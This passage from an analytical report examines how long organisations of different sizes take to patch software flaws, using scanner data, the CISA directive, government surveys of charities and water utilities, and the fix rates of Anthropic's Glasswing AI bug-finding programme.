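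A flaw counts as "fully fixed" only when an organisation has patched every affected machine. If each machine has a 99% chance of getting a patch, a clinic with five machines completes 95% of its fixes and a company with 500 completes fewer than 1%. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the machines stayed vulnerable, and it makes large organisations look worse than equally careful small ones. The 43-day figure probably understates how long patching takes for organisations of every size, because it leaves out flaws they never finished fixing.

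Verizon attributes the decline to volume, and a rough calculation supports this, though multiplying an overall share by a median gives only an approximate answer. Both 38% of 11 flaws and 26% of 16 flaws come to about 4.2. The typical organisation seems to have fully fixed about four flaws in each year, however many it faced, much like the hospital that can install only 80 fixes a year. Capacity did grow by another measure, as organisations closed 480 million instances from the 2025 group, against 285 million from the 2024 group. They patched many more machines, but did not fix more flaws on all the affected machines.

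Verizon's survival curve, drawn from more than a billion Qualys records, complicates this explanation. The table gives the share of instances still open at each point after CISA listed the flaw.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Year to October 2022 | Year to October 2023 | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
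| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total instances | 69 million | 121 million | 296 million | 527 million |

In 2024 the number of instances more than doubled, yet patching got faster at every point. In 2025 the number rose by 78%, and patching slowed to roughly its 2023 pace. So a heavier load does not always slow patching. Four years of data are too few to show whether it does so only past some limit, or whether the extra instances in 2024 were easier to fix, such as browser flaws that an automatic update removes from thousands of machines at once.

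Verizon suspects there is a limit to how fast organisations can patch. After seven days, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open "regardless of year, volume or organizational maturity", and it compares this ceiling to the speed of light. The figures for separate years support the claim about year and volume. The claim about maturity is harder to check, because the published curves are not split by the quality of an organisation's patching programme. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that a minority of organisations consistently do better than the curve. Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that automation can close the gap and extra staff cannot. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not compare automation with extra staff.

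The organisations that do better start patching before CISA lists a flaw, using other signs that attackers will exploit it. Organisations fixed 17% of instances before the listing in 2024 and 12% in 2025, although the number fixed early rose from 49 million to 64 million. The fall in the share fixed early accounts for about five points of the eight-point rise in instances still open seven days after listing. An organisation below the cyber poverty line is unlikely to have the staff or the paid intelligence to act early, so it will probably start patching only after the flaw is listed.

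Repair had almost stopped by the end of the curve. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the last 12 weeks, and about 47 million instances from the 2025 group were still open. A single flaw can also have a long tail of slow repairs. Repairs of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common toolkit for building business software, took 266 days on average, more than five times the median. Qualys blames forgotten servers, laptops away from the office and machines whose owners put off the work. A rich company can have all of these, so a long tail does not by itself show that an organisation is poor.

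All these figures run only to late 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that this was before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the first of the models that set off the current surge in bug-finding. Organisations were already falling behind before that surge began, so it cannot have caused the decline in 2025.

### Are small organisations slower?

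Among customers of the scanning company Intruder, small organisations patch faster than larger ones. Intruder's *2025 Exposure Management Index* (2025) analyses 3,000 organisations with between one and 2,000 employees. In 2025, those with fewer than 50 employees took an average of 14 days to fix a critical flaw, and the larger ones took 17. The averages in 2024 were 20 and 38 days, so the gap narrowed from 18 days to three.

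Intruder's explanation, which is plausible, is that larger firms have more old systems, more testing and more people who must approve a change. In a company of 20 people, the person who reads the notice may also install the patch, while in a bank the security team has to ask another department to do it. Richer organisations can afford more staff and tools, but they usually have more computers to patch too.

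The averages can include only flaws that somebody fixed, though, and Intruder's accounts differ on whether its 30-day figure has the same limit. In an article for BleepingComputer (2025), the company reports that customers fix 89% of *resolved* critical flaws within 30 days. Its press release (Intruder, 2025) gives the figure as 89% of critical flaws *identified*. If the first version is right, a firm could fix nine flaws in a week, ignore another 90 and still score 100%.

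Sector may also explain some of the difference. Software companies were the fastest, at 13 days, followed by finance at 22. The small customers of an online scanning service may well include many software start-ups, whose systems are new and run in the cloud. If so, the 14-day average is a poor guide to how quickly a 40-person charity with an old file server patches. Resilient Cyber (2025), a newsletter that reviewed the index, lists healthcare among the sectors slower than software. Since finance was second, healthcare must have averaged more than 22 days, and the data cover only healthcare organisations that pay for scanning.

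A later index from Intruder (2026) extends to larger organisations, but it measures how long customers took to remove things that should not face the internet, such as databases and administrators' login pages, which is slightly different from patching. Removing them often requires no patch from a supplier, so the index measures how fast customers can act once they know about a problem.

| Intruder customers, March 2025 to March 2026 | Average days to remove an exposure |
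|---|---|
| Small organisations | 14–18 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 employees | 56 |
| Retail | 10 |
| Banks | 11 |
| Other financial services | 24 |
| Automotive and pharmaceutical | 43 |
| Insurance | Nearly 50 |

Small organisations again patch much faster than large ones, and patching times vary as much by sector as by size. Insurers and drug companies are not poor, but they take four times as long as shops. Among organisations that already pay for a scanner, having more money does not seem to speed up patching. Complexity probably matters more. Intruder's customers with over 5,000 employees had almost 35 times as many internet-facing systems as those with 51 to 250.

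Verizon's data do not show how long small businesses take to patch. Its chapter on small businesses, which it defines as those with fewer than 1,000 employees, describes how attackers broke in and what they took, but gives no patch times. The small-business infographic from Verizon (2026) gives a median of 43 days to a full fix, but that figure covers organisations of all sizes, not small businesses alone.

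Patching times are even harder to measure at utilities and factories. If a scan can permanently disable a pump controller, as Ellis warns, a careful operator will not scan it, and the controller never enters the records. Patch latency also cannot be calculated for a 30-year-old controller whose manufacturer has closed, because no fix will ever come out. The average therefore leaves out equipment that is always exposed.

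Corporate network equipment gives a rough idea of how long patching takes when it means taking an essential device out of service. Qualys found a median of 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the software that runs many Cisco routers and switches, and 231 days for one in F5's traffic-management devices. Most of the owners were companies with professional network staff. A water system with one part-time operator could patch faster because it has only a few devices, but it would have no spare to run on while it patched.

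### Organisations without a scanner

Almost all the organisations in scanner data have chosen to spend money on security. Qualys has more than 10,000 customers, including most of the Fortune 100. Intruder's customers are smaller, but they have also bought a scanner. The organisations that Nather described are largely missing from this data.

The survival curve is skewed even more towards rich organisations because it counts instances rather than organisations. A company with 100,000 machines counts as much as 10,000 clinics with ten machines each. Verizon's median of 43 days avoids this by summarising each organisation separately, but neither measure includes clinics without a vulnerability scanner.

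This omission distorts comparisons by size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 small charities own a scanner and patch in 14 days, and the other 900 take 100 days. The true average is about 91 days, but the scanning company's records show 14. If nearly every larger organisation owns a scanner and patches in 17 days, the company will report that small organisations are faster, which is true only among its customers. The 100-day figure is invented, and scanner records cannot supply the real one. But Intruder's finding could be accurate even if the typical small organisation takes several times longer to patch than the typical large one.

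Qualys' own records contain a hint that the missing organisations patch more slowly. In the first year, customers fixed 22.5% of instances before CISA listed the flaw. In the second year, when the data covered a broader set of organisations, the figure fell to 6.3%. Qualys attributes the drop partly to the wider range of customers and partly to the growth of CISA's list, which was new in the first year. The evidence is weak, however, because the share of instances still open after 28 days also fell over the same period.

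An organisation that has a scanner may still patch slowly. A customer that could not afford to act on the findings, as in Nather's $2,000 example, would appear in the data as slow to patch until it stopped paying for the scanner. After that, the data would no longer include its unpatched flaws.

The fifteen-day figure for the bank is therefore more reliable than the ninety-day figure for the hospital. Fifteen days is close to what Intruder measured in finance and banking. Ninety days is possible, since a fifth of instances of known exploited vulnerabilities stay open that long even in Qualys' data, but the scanner records don't show whether those instances belong to poor organisations. Surveys and inspections of staff and budgets are a better guide to poor organisations, though less precise.

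### CISA's three-day deadline

Official deadlines are much shorter than any of these measurements. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which tells federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws, and gave as one reason that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Tenable, another scanning company, explains that the deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

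- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine?

If the flaw is on the KEV list and gives an attacker total control, the agency has three days to patch it, whatever the other answers are. The agency must also check for signs that attackers have already got in, a step called "forensic triage". A sales sheet from the security company Delinea lists the lower tiers as three days without the check, 14 days, 60 days, and deferral until the next scheduled upgrade.

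A three-day deadline is severe when most known exploited instances are still open after seven days. *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, calls the deadlines shorter than those of most mature enterprises and notes that they run in calendar days. A three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday, which may be before a part-time operator is next at work. IANS expects the forensic check to be mainly a search of logs for known traces of attackers, which an organisation that keeps no logs could not do.

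According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive applies to the information systems of civilian agencies in the federal executive branch, so it does not bind a village water system or a county hospital. Contractors are not directly subject to it, though agencies must review the contracts of those that run or support their systems. AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure to follow it too, but encouragement does not give them the staff to do so. Even agencies may miss their deadlines. SecurityWeek notes that CISA's 2021 directive on known exploited flaws did not penalise those that were late.

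Some small organisations may benefit indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. A small charity gets the faster patching without doing anything if its cloud provider runs the same system for federal customers, but not if the provider keeps a separate system for government.

The directive could also raise the cyber poverty line. A CISA official told AFCEA that most of the agency's directives could serve other organisations as best practices or requirements. If insurers or regulators treated three days as the test of adequate protection, many organisations now above the line would fall below it, including some with good patching programmes.

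The permission to wait may be the more useful part for an organisation with little capacity. Delinea reports that CISA expects about 1% of instances to fall into the gravest tier and about 60% to qualify for deferral. The hospital that can install 80 fixes a year and faces 200 could keep up if it could safely defer 60% of them until a scheduled upgrade, since 80 would remain. The real proportion would vary with the software it runs, and the low share of gravest-tier cases would be little help in a month when several flaws in its remote-access program reach the KEV list together.

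CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE for free, so the hospital would not need an analyst to work them out. Only the hospital can answer the fourth, which is whether the affected machine faces the internet, and to do so it needs an up-to-date list of its machines.

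## Surveys and inspections of water utilities, hospitals and NGOs

Governments have surveyed and inspected some of the organisations missing from the scanner records, though they mostly ask about staff and rules and seldom about how fast an organisation patches. The results can't confirm the hospital's 90-day delay or the water system's 105-day delay, but they show why delays that long are plausible.

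### British businesses and charities

The most careful survey is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between August and December 2025, the polling company Ipsos interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, asking for the person most responsible for cyber security at each. Interviewers read out a list of controls, including "a policy to apply software security updates within 14 days", and asked which ones the organisation had.

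| Share of organisations with | All businesses | 50 to 249 employees | 250 or more employees | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy of updating within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| A written list of critical data, systems or assets | 29% | 59% | 70% | 29% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| An outside cyber security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% | 25% |

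The share of businesses with a policy on software updates rose from 32% to 34% in a year, which is within the margin of error. About 97% of British employers have fewer than 50 staff, so the share among those small firms must also be about a third. The share among charities is 53 percentage points lower than among large businesses.

However, organisations with a patching policy may not follow it. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw on every machine, and some of those organisations presumably have a policy with a shorter deadline. Conversely, a charity with no policy may be fully patched because its laptops update automatically.

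The survey gives better information on who does the work. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, the person responsible for security had an IT job in only 3% of cases and was more often the owner or chief executive. In businesses with 10 to 49 employees, that person was most often an office manager. In 35% of charities it was a trustee, usually an unpaid volunteer. Small businesses partly make up for this by paying an outside provider, as 64% of those with 10 to 49 employees do. One construction firm told DSIT that its provider now looks for flaws and fixes them. Three-quarters of charities have no outside provider.

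Money is only part of the reason. The share of charities whose leaders treat security as a high priority fell from 68% to 60% in a year, and from 64% to 53% among those with an income below £100,000. Nather suspects that the smallest organisations feel less of a target, which would explain the fall, but so would more pressing worries that year.

These figures probably overstate how secure small organisations are. Only 7% of the businesses and 13% of the charities that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview, or 13% and 27% after allowing for unusable phone numbers and ineligible organisations. A charity without the staff to answer the phone is unlikely to have anyone to install patches, although DSIT points out that a low response rate does not prove bias. DSIT also accepts that people may give answers that make their organisation look good. Some respondents do not know the answers, and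 22% of those in charge of security at businesses could not say whether their business had any insurance against cyberattack.

In the same survey, 69% of large businesses noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. This is weak evidence that small firms are safer, because firms without monitoring notice fewer of the incidents they suffer. Most of the reported incidents were also phishing (fraudulent emails and websites), which patching does little to prevent.

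### American water systems

The United States has about 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, but together they supply only 7% of customers. That is about 40,000 systems, averaging fewer than 600 people each. Fewer than 10% of systems supply 84% of customers.

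In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, Tisdale (2026) told Congress that in most rural water systems one person treats the water, reads the meters, drives and answers the phone, sometimes with a part-time helper. Fifty-seven percent of rural operators plan to retire within ten years, and nearly a third within five. Tisdale, a former White House official who now campaigns for more federal help, also said that small communities pay three to five times as much per resident for security tools as large ones. Fewer residents share the price in a small system. The $2,000 that Nather priced in 2011 would cost each resident about $3.50 in an average small system and four cents in a town of 50,000.

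Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told the same hearing that legal requirements for clean water can also take precedence over security for both money and attention. Hinchman works for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Nobody has good figures for what utilities spend on security. WaterWorld's *EPA OIG flags gaps in tracking drinking water security investments* reports that even for federal infrastructure funds, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacks the oversight to track how the money is improving security.

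Two widely cited inspection results for water systems seem to conflict. In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements. That October, its inspector general scanned 1,062 systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, or 9%.

The 70% figure counts violations of a law that requires utilities to assess their risks, write an emergency plan and certify to the EPA that they have done both. The law doesn't require utilities to patch their machines, so the figure doesn't measure how many have done so. The law also applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so smaller systems cannot violate it, however exposed they are.

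The 9% figure is closer to a measure of exposure, but it covers only systems that serve 50,000 people or more. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) describes a passive scan, from the outside, of more than 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domains. The scan could not show whether a pump controller behind the firewall was up to date. The scoring covered matters such as email security as well as software flaws, and it also reflected how often a problem appeared. This may be why the 97 systems serve an average of about 274,000 people each, against 182,000 for all those scanned, because a bigger utility has more addresses where problems can be found. Another 211 systems had lesser problems, namely login pages or similar portals visible from the internet.

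EPA inspectors also found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. An attacker who can log in with the manufacturer's password does not need a software flaw, so using AI to find and fix more flaws barely raises or lowers that utility's exposure. The EPA (2026) says it identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and directly eliminated 350 of those weaknesses. The remedies it lists are mostly stronger logins and tighter access controls, which may protect the weakest utilities more than patching would.

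No comparable inspection covers the small systems, so the government knows least about the organisations most likely to be below the line. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the security of control equipment during the inspections they already make every three years. Opponents went to court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October. GAO's findings on small systems come from documents, visits and interviews with officials at systems it selected. This is a good way to learn what the problems are, but it cannot show how common they are. Hinchman reports that the EPA has since identified significant limits to its legal authority over security at small drinking water systems.

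### Hospitals

DSIT's survey excludes public bodies such as NHS hospitals but includes private health and social care businesses. One small firm evidently knew it needed new computers, but said it couldn't simply find £18,000 for them given the state of the economy.

Regulation may make health organisations better at security paperwork than other organisations of their size. DSIT found in its interviews that organisations in highly regulated sectors such as healthcare were more likely to check their suppliers formally, and one healthcare charity said it did so every year. However, checking a supplier does not let a hospital fix the supplier's product. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), an international survey of business and security leaders, health and consumer organisations said their main supply-chain risk was being unable to assure the integrity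 of other companies' software, hardware and services. Organisations in energy, finance and manufacturing worried most that they could not see far enough into their supply chains. The health category is too broad to show much about hospitals in particular, but the answer is consistent with hospitals' reliance on equipment that they did not build and may not alter.

None of this shows how a county hospital compares with a large urban one, and the healthcare estimate that Herr and colleagues cite is nine years old. Hospitals also depend on organisations that may be less secure. Hinchman notes that hospitals need water for patient care, so one that patches everything on day 15 can still be affected by an attack on a water utility that patches on day 105.

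### NGOs and organisations in poorer countries

In a World Economic Forum survey, 37% of respondents from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) rated their own organisation's cyber resilience as insufficient, compared with 23% in the public sector and 11% in the private sector. Small organisations, as measured by revenue, were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience. A shortage of security skills was among the greatest challenges for 46% of small organisations and 29% of large ones.

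The ratings have the same weakness as Cisco's survey, because "insufficient" depends on what people think they need. Of the organisations that rated their resilience insufficient, 85% said they lacked the people and skills to meet their security goals. This is weaker evidence of a link between skills and resilience than it looks, because the same person answered both questions, and someone gloomy about one is likely to be gloomy about the other.

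Some of the comparisons rest on very few people. The Forum reports that 63% of chief executives at insufficiently resilient organisations named lack of funds as a top challenge, compared with 15% at highly resilient ones. All its percentages for the weaker group are rounded sixteenths, and all those for the stronger group are rounded twenty-sevenths. The groups therefore probably had 16 and 27 members, which would mean that ten chief executives in the weaker group and four in the stronger one named lack of funds. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the exact percentages mean little.

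Skills are scarcest in poorer regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 63% of organisations said they lacked critical people and skills, and in Latin America and the Caribbean 65% did. The figures were slightly higher among chief executives in the two regions, at 70% and 69%, though the survey included little more than 100 chief executives worldwide. The regional averages also combine banks with clinics, and Latin America contains few low-income countries. The figures suggest that an African charity would find it harder than a British one to hire a technician even if it had the money, but they do not show how many African charities are below the cyber poverty line.

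DSIT's survey gives a more detailed picture of small NGOs, because about three-quarters of the British charities it represents have an income below £100,000. Only 35% of charities allow access solely through devices the organisation owns, compared with 66% of businesses. At many of the other charities, staff and volunteers presumably work on their own laptops, which the charity does not keep a list of and cannot require them to update. A relief organisation with volunteers in several countries would have the same problem on a larger scale.

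### What stops a patch besides money

Cheap AI labour could do some of the work that these organisations cannot afford to pay people for. How much it would help depends on why they are late to patch.

Many organisations do not know what equipment they have. Nine of the 16 or so chief executives at insufficiently resilient organisations named poor visibility of their own equipment as a top challenge, against five of the 27. Only 29% of British businesses have a written list of critical assets, and even that may omit an old file server that nobody considers critical. AI is a promising tool for this job because it could build an inventory from invoices, network logs and photographs of machine labels, then match it against each month's notices. Scanning everything would be unsafe, given Ellis's warning about pump controllers, and somebody would still have to visit the pumping station to take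 the photographs.

Testing patches is harder to delegate. A bank can try a patch on a spare copy of its system before installing it on the real one. A village with one controller has no spare, so it finds out whether the patch works only when it restarts the pumps. AI can read the supplier's notes, warn of likely conflicts and write a plan for undoing the change. It could also simulate the controller, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the controller's documentation, and old equipment may have hardly any. Updates are also becoming harder to judge. The World Economic Forum observes that suppliers often use them to add AI features, which organisations with few resources struggle to understand or control.

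Some equipment cannot be shut down as soon as a fix arrives. Suppose the hospital that installs 80 fixes a year spends two hours working out which machines need each fix, two hours testing it and two hours installing it. If AI took over the first two tasks, the same staff could install 240 fixes a year, enough to clear the 200 that arrive. But if the hospital can shut down its patient monitors only once a quarter, a fix for them will still wait about 45 days on average, and sometimes three months. To avoid that wait, the hospital needs spare monitors or a design that lets it update one ward at a time, and both cost money.

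In other cases the operator has no right to make the change. Manufacturers of medical devices and industrial machines often reserve software changes for themselves, for safety reasons or under the contract. AI might help the manufacturer write and test a fix sooner, but it can do little for a hospital that has to wait for that fix. Small customers have little influence over suppliers, even when they know exactly what is wrong. A medium-sized business told DSIT that it adopted a new customer database even though it had pointed out beforehand that the product did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

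Products past support are worse, because no official fix will come. Rich organisations have this problem too. A large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines depend on old software that would fail Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certificate. Hinchman cites a task force's finding that ageing control systems in the water sector are often incompatible with modern security measures, and that weaker utilities may be unable to upgrade them. AI could perhaps write an unofficial patch for an abandoned product, but someone would still have to install it on a 30-year-old controller and take responsibility if the water supply failed.

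Ellis describes a 100-day project, launched in September 2026 at the Institute for Security and Technology, that is looking for other answers. One working group is assessing ideas, including patching other people's systems without their consent, and will score them on whether they are lawful, ethical, effective and fast enough. Corman, who developed the project, expects most solutions for now to come from engineering, such as disconnecting a system that its owner cannot afford to protect. An AI model can recommend disconnecting a system, but the operator has to know how to run the pumps by hand, and fewer people will know how as experienced operators retire.

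The organisations that need cheap AI labour may also be the last to get it. Tisdale told Congress that many rural utilities lack the broadband to run modern security tools or even to distribute patches. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of respondents said limited knowledge and skills were an obstacle to using AI for security, and smaller organisations, governments and NGOs were behind larger companies in adopting it. In Britain, 45% of large businesses had adopted some AI tool by late 2025, compared with 18% of charities, and 57% of charities said AI was not relevant to them.

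Small firms may not have to adopt AI themselves if their outside provider uses it to look after many customers at once. That would help most businesses with 10 to 49 employees. Most charities would need to find a provider first, and so would a water system whose only technical adviser is its operator.

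## Results from AI bug-finding programmes

Most of the flaws AI models have found in open-source software still have no fix that operators can install. Companies that scan their own code fix flaws faster and often send the fixes to customers automatically.

Most of the published figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Selected partners use Anthropic's Mythos models to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

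### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less severe bugs. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot work out this total either, because the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records.

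The open-source search is better documented. Mythos had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. At the latter rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75 (14%).

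Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed. It was also probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without an advisory. But it accepted that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report more slowly. It said a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Like the averages in the scanner records, this figure presumably leaves out unfixed flaws, which were 455 of the 530.

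Timing no longer explains much. The table compares Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May with Anthropic's latest update, and covers flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

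The 90 days for the first 1,596 reports ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to those reports, about 60% of them would still be open in November, unless many turned out to be mistakes or duplicates. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. This queue is similar to the one at the hospital that can install 80 fixes a year, but it forms earlier, before there are fixes to install.

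Fewer than 4,458 flaws in the queue really need a fix, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without having an outside firm check them. However, the firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic has sent only 1,862 reports after such a check. Some of the remaining findings will be flaws that the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report.

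Anthropic's search reaches software that poor organisations use. More than a third of the roughly 90 CVE records on its public dashboard belong to three projects: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the free office suite LibreOffice. The list also includes DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect data from clinics, and open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data.

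### Why the fix rates differ

Quoted fix rates for Glasswing may range from 0.6% to 18%. Some people count fixes from the dashboard, while others use Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which publicly lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. Garrity compared the two for VulnCheck in September and found 421 fixes on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The November ledger figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

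| How the rate is calculated | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger fixes as a share of all candidates | 202 of 26,153 (0.8%) | 217 of 37,966 (0.6%) |
| Ledger fixes as a share of ledger entries | 202 of 2,736 (7.4%) | 217 of 7,349 (3.0%) |
| Dashboard fixes as a share of all candidates | 421 of 26,153 (1.6%) | 629 of 37,966 (1.7%) |
| Dashboard fixes as a share of reported flaws | 421 of about 2,298 (18%) | 629 of 5,087 (12%) |

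The 2,298 figure is the number of September ledger entries marked as reported or fixed. The same count for November is 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total, so this count is probably a fair substitute for the dashboard figure.

Dividing fixes by all candidates mainly measures how fast Anthropic can check and report flaws. Maintainers have not been told about 87% of the candidates, so they could have fixed those only by chance. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a better measure of how maintainers respond to reports. It fell from 18% to 12% because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports in two months, while fixes rose by half.

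The ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard partly because it probably marks a flaw as fixed only when the disclosure period ends, while the dashboard counts a fix as soon as it comes out. Anthropic names the affected project only at the end of that period, and Garrity could assign all 202 fixed entries to named projects. Each entry starts as a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can read the description from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the string to confirm that the text has not changed.

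That would explain a delay of about 45 days. But the 421 flaws that maintainers had fixed by early September should have passed that limit by late October, and the November ledger still showed only 217. Either Anthropic is holding back many details for longer than usual or its records are out of date. Garrity found other mismatches, such as 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in a separate CVE list, and suspects that AI helps compile the ledger and too few people check it.

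VulnCheck complained in November that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. That figure is correct for the ledger, but it is misleading about how many flaws were fixed, because the dashboard's count rose by 208. Maintainers are still fixing flaws at about the same pace as in the summer, but reports are arriving much faster.

### Objections from Schneier, VulnCheck and curl

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about so many discoveries and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details for the usual reason, to give operators time to patch first. The ledger partly addresses the objection, because outsiders can eventually inspect each open-source flaw. Until then, a fingerprint shows only that Anthropic recorded something,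 and the record could be mistaken. The partners' 10,000 flaws have no ledger, so Schneier's objection still applies to that larger claim.

Severity ratings are easier to check. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms' figure of 62.4% in May also suggests that Claude overrates severity. The maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so this comparison leaves out reports they thought too trivial to publish, and the true difference could be larger. Inflated ratings harm maintainers most, because they have to decide which report to read first. Operators usually see a rating only after a maintainer has corrected it.

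Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of products, shows the work that bug reports create. Of the five findings from Mythos's first scan of curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that many people replied that curl is among the most heavily reviewed programs in existence. If so, it would be a poor guide to what Mythos finds elsewhere.

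A second, larger batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic launched in October that sends maintainers a model's findings without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 candidates and had managed to review only about 6,000. Curl signed up, and Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one email then announced 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low and one medium. VulnCheck reports that of the first 34, the curl team rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, which means it had rejected about three-quarters of those it had judged.

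This result and Anthropic's current true-positive rate of 94.2% measure different things, although VulnCheck sees a conflict between them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of findings that an outside firm reviewed and confirmed as real, and no firm had reviewed the curl batch. The rate also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, so a true positive can still give the maintainer nothing useful to do.

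VulnCheck also misreads the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings. The duplicates are still a fault, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that nearly 5,000 unverified reports had gone to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. After Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, 3,225 were left. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's analysis.

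There is better evidence that other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in June VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg expects that somebody else would have reported the 45 flaws in curl if Anthropic had not. These cases support Anthropic's view that discoveries no longer stay private for long. In Rescorla's model, that makes publishing a fix more worthwhile. The cases cannot show how often attackers find the same flaws, because attackers do not submit patches for the flaws they find.

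VulnCheck's most serious objection is that OSS Scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Stenberg's team asked for the reports, so this work was not imposed on it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports, which excludes the projects most in need of help. Anthropic also prefers established projects with many users, so a little-known component in a pump controller may not qualify, and its maintainer may be too busy to apply.

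### Owners who repair their own code

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. A few months later, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, so it kept up with a twelvefold increase in the number found.

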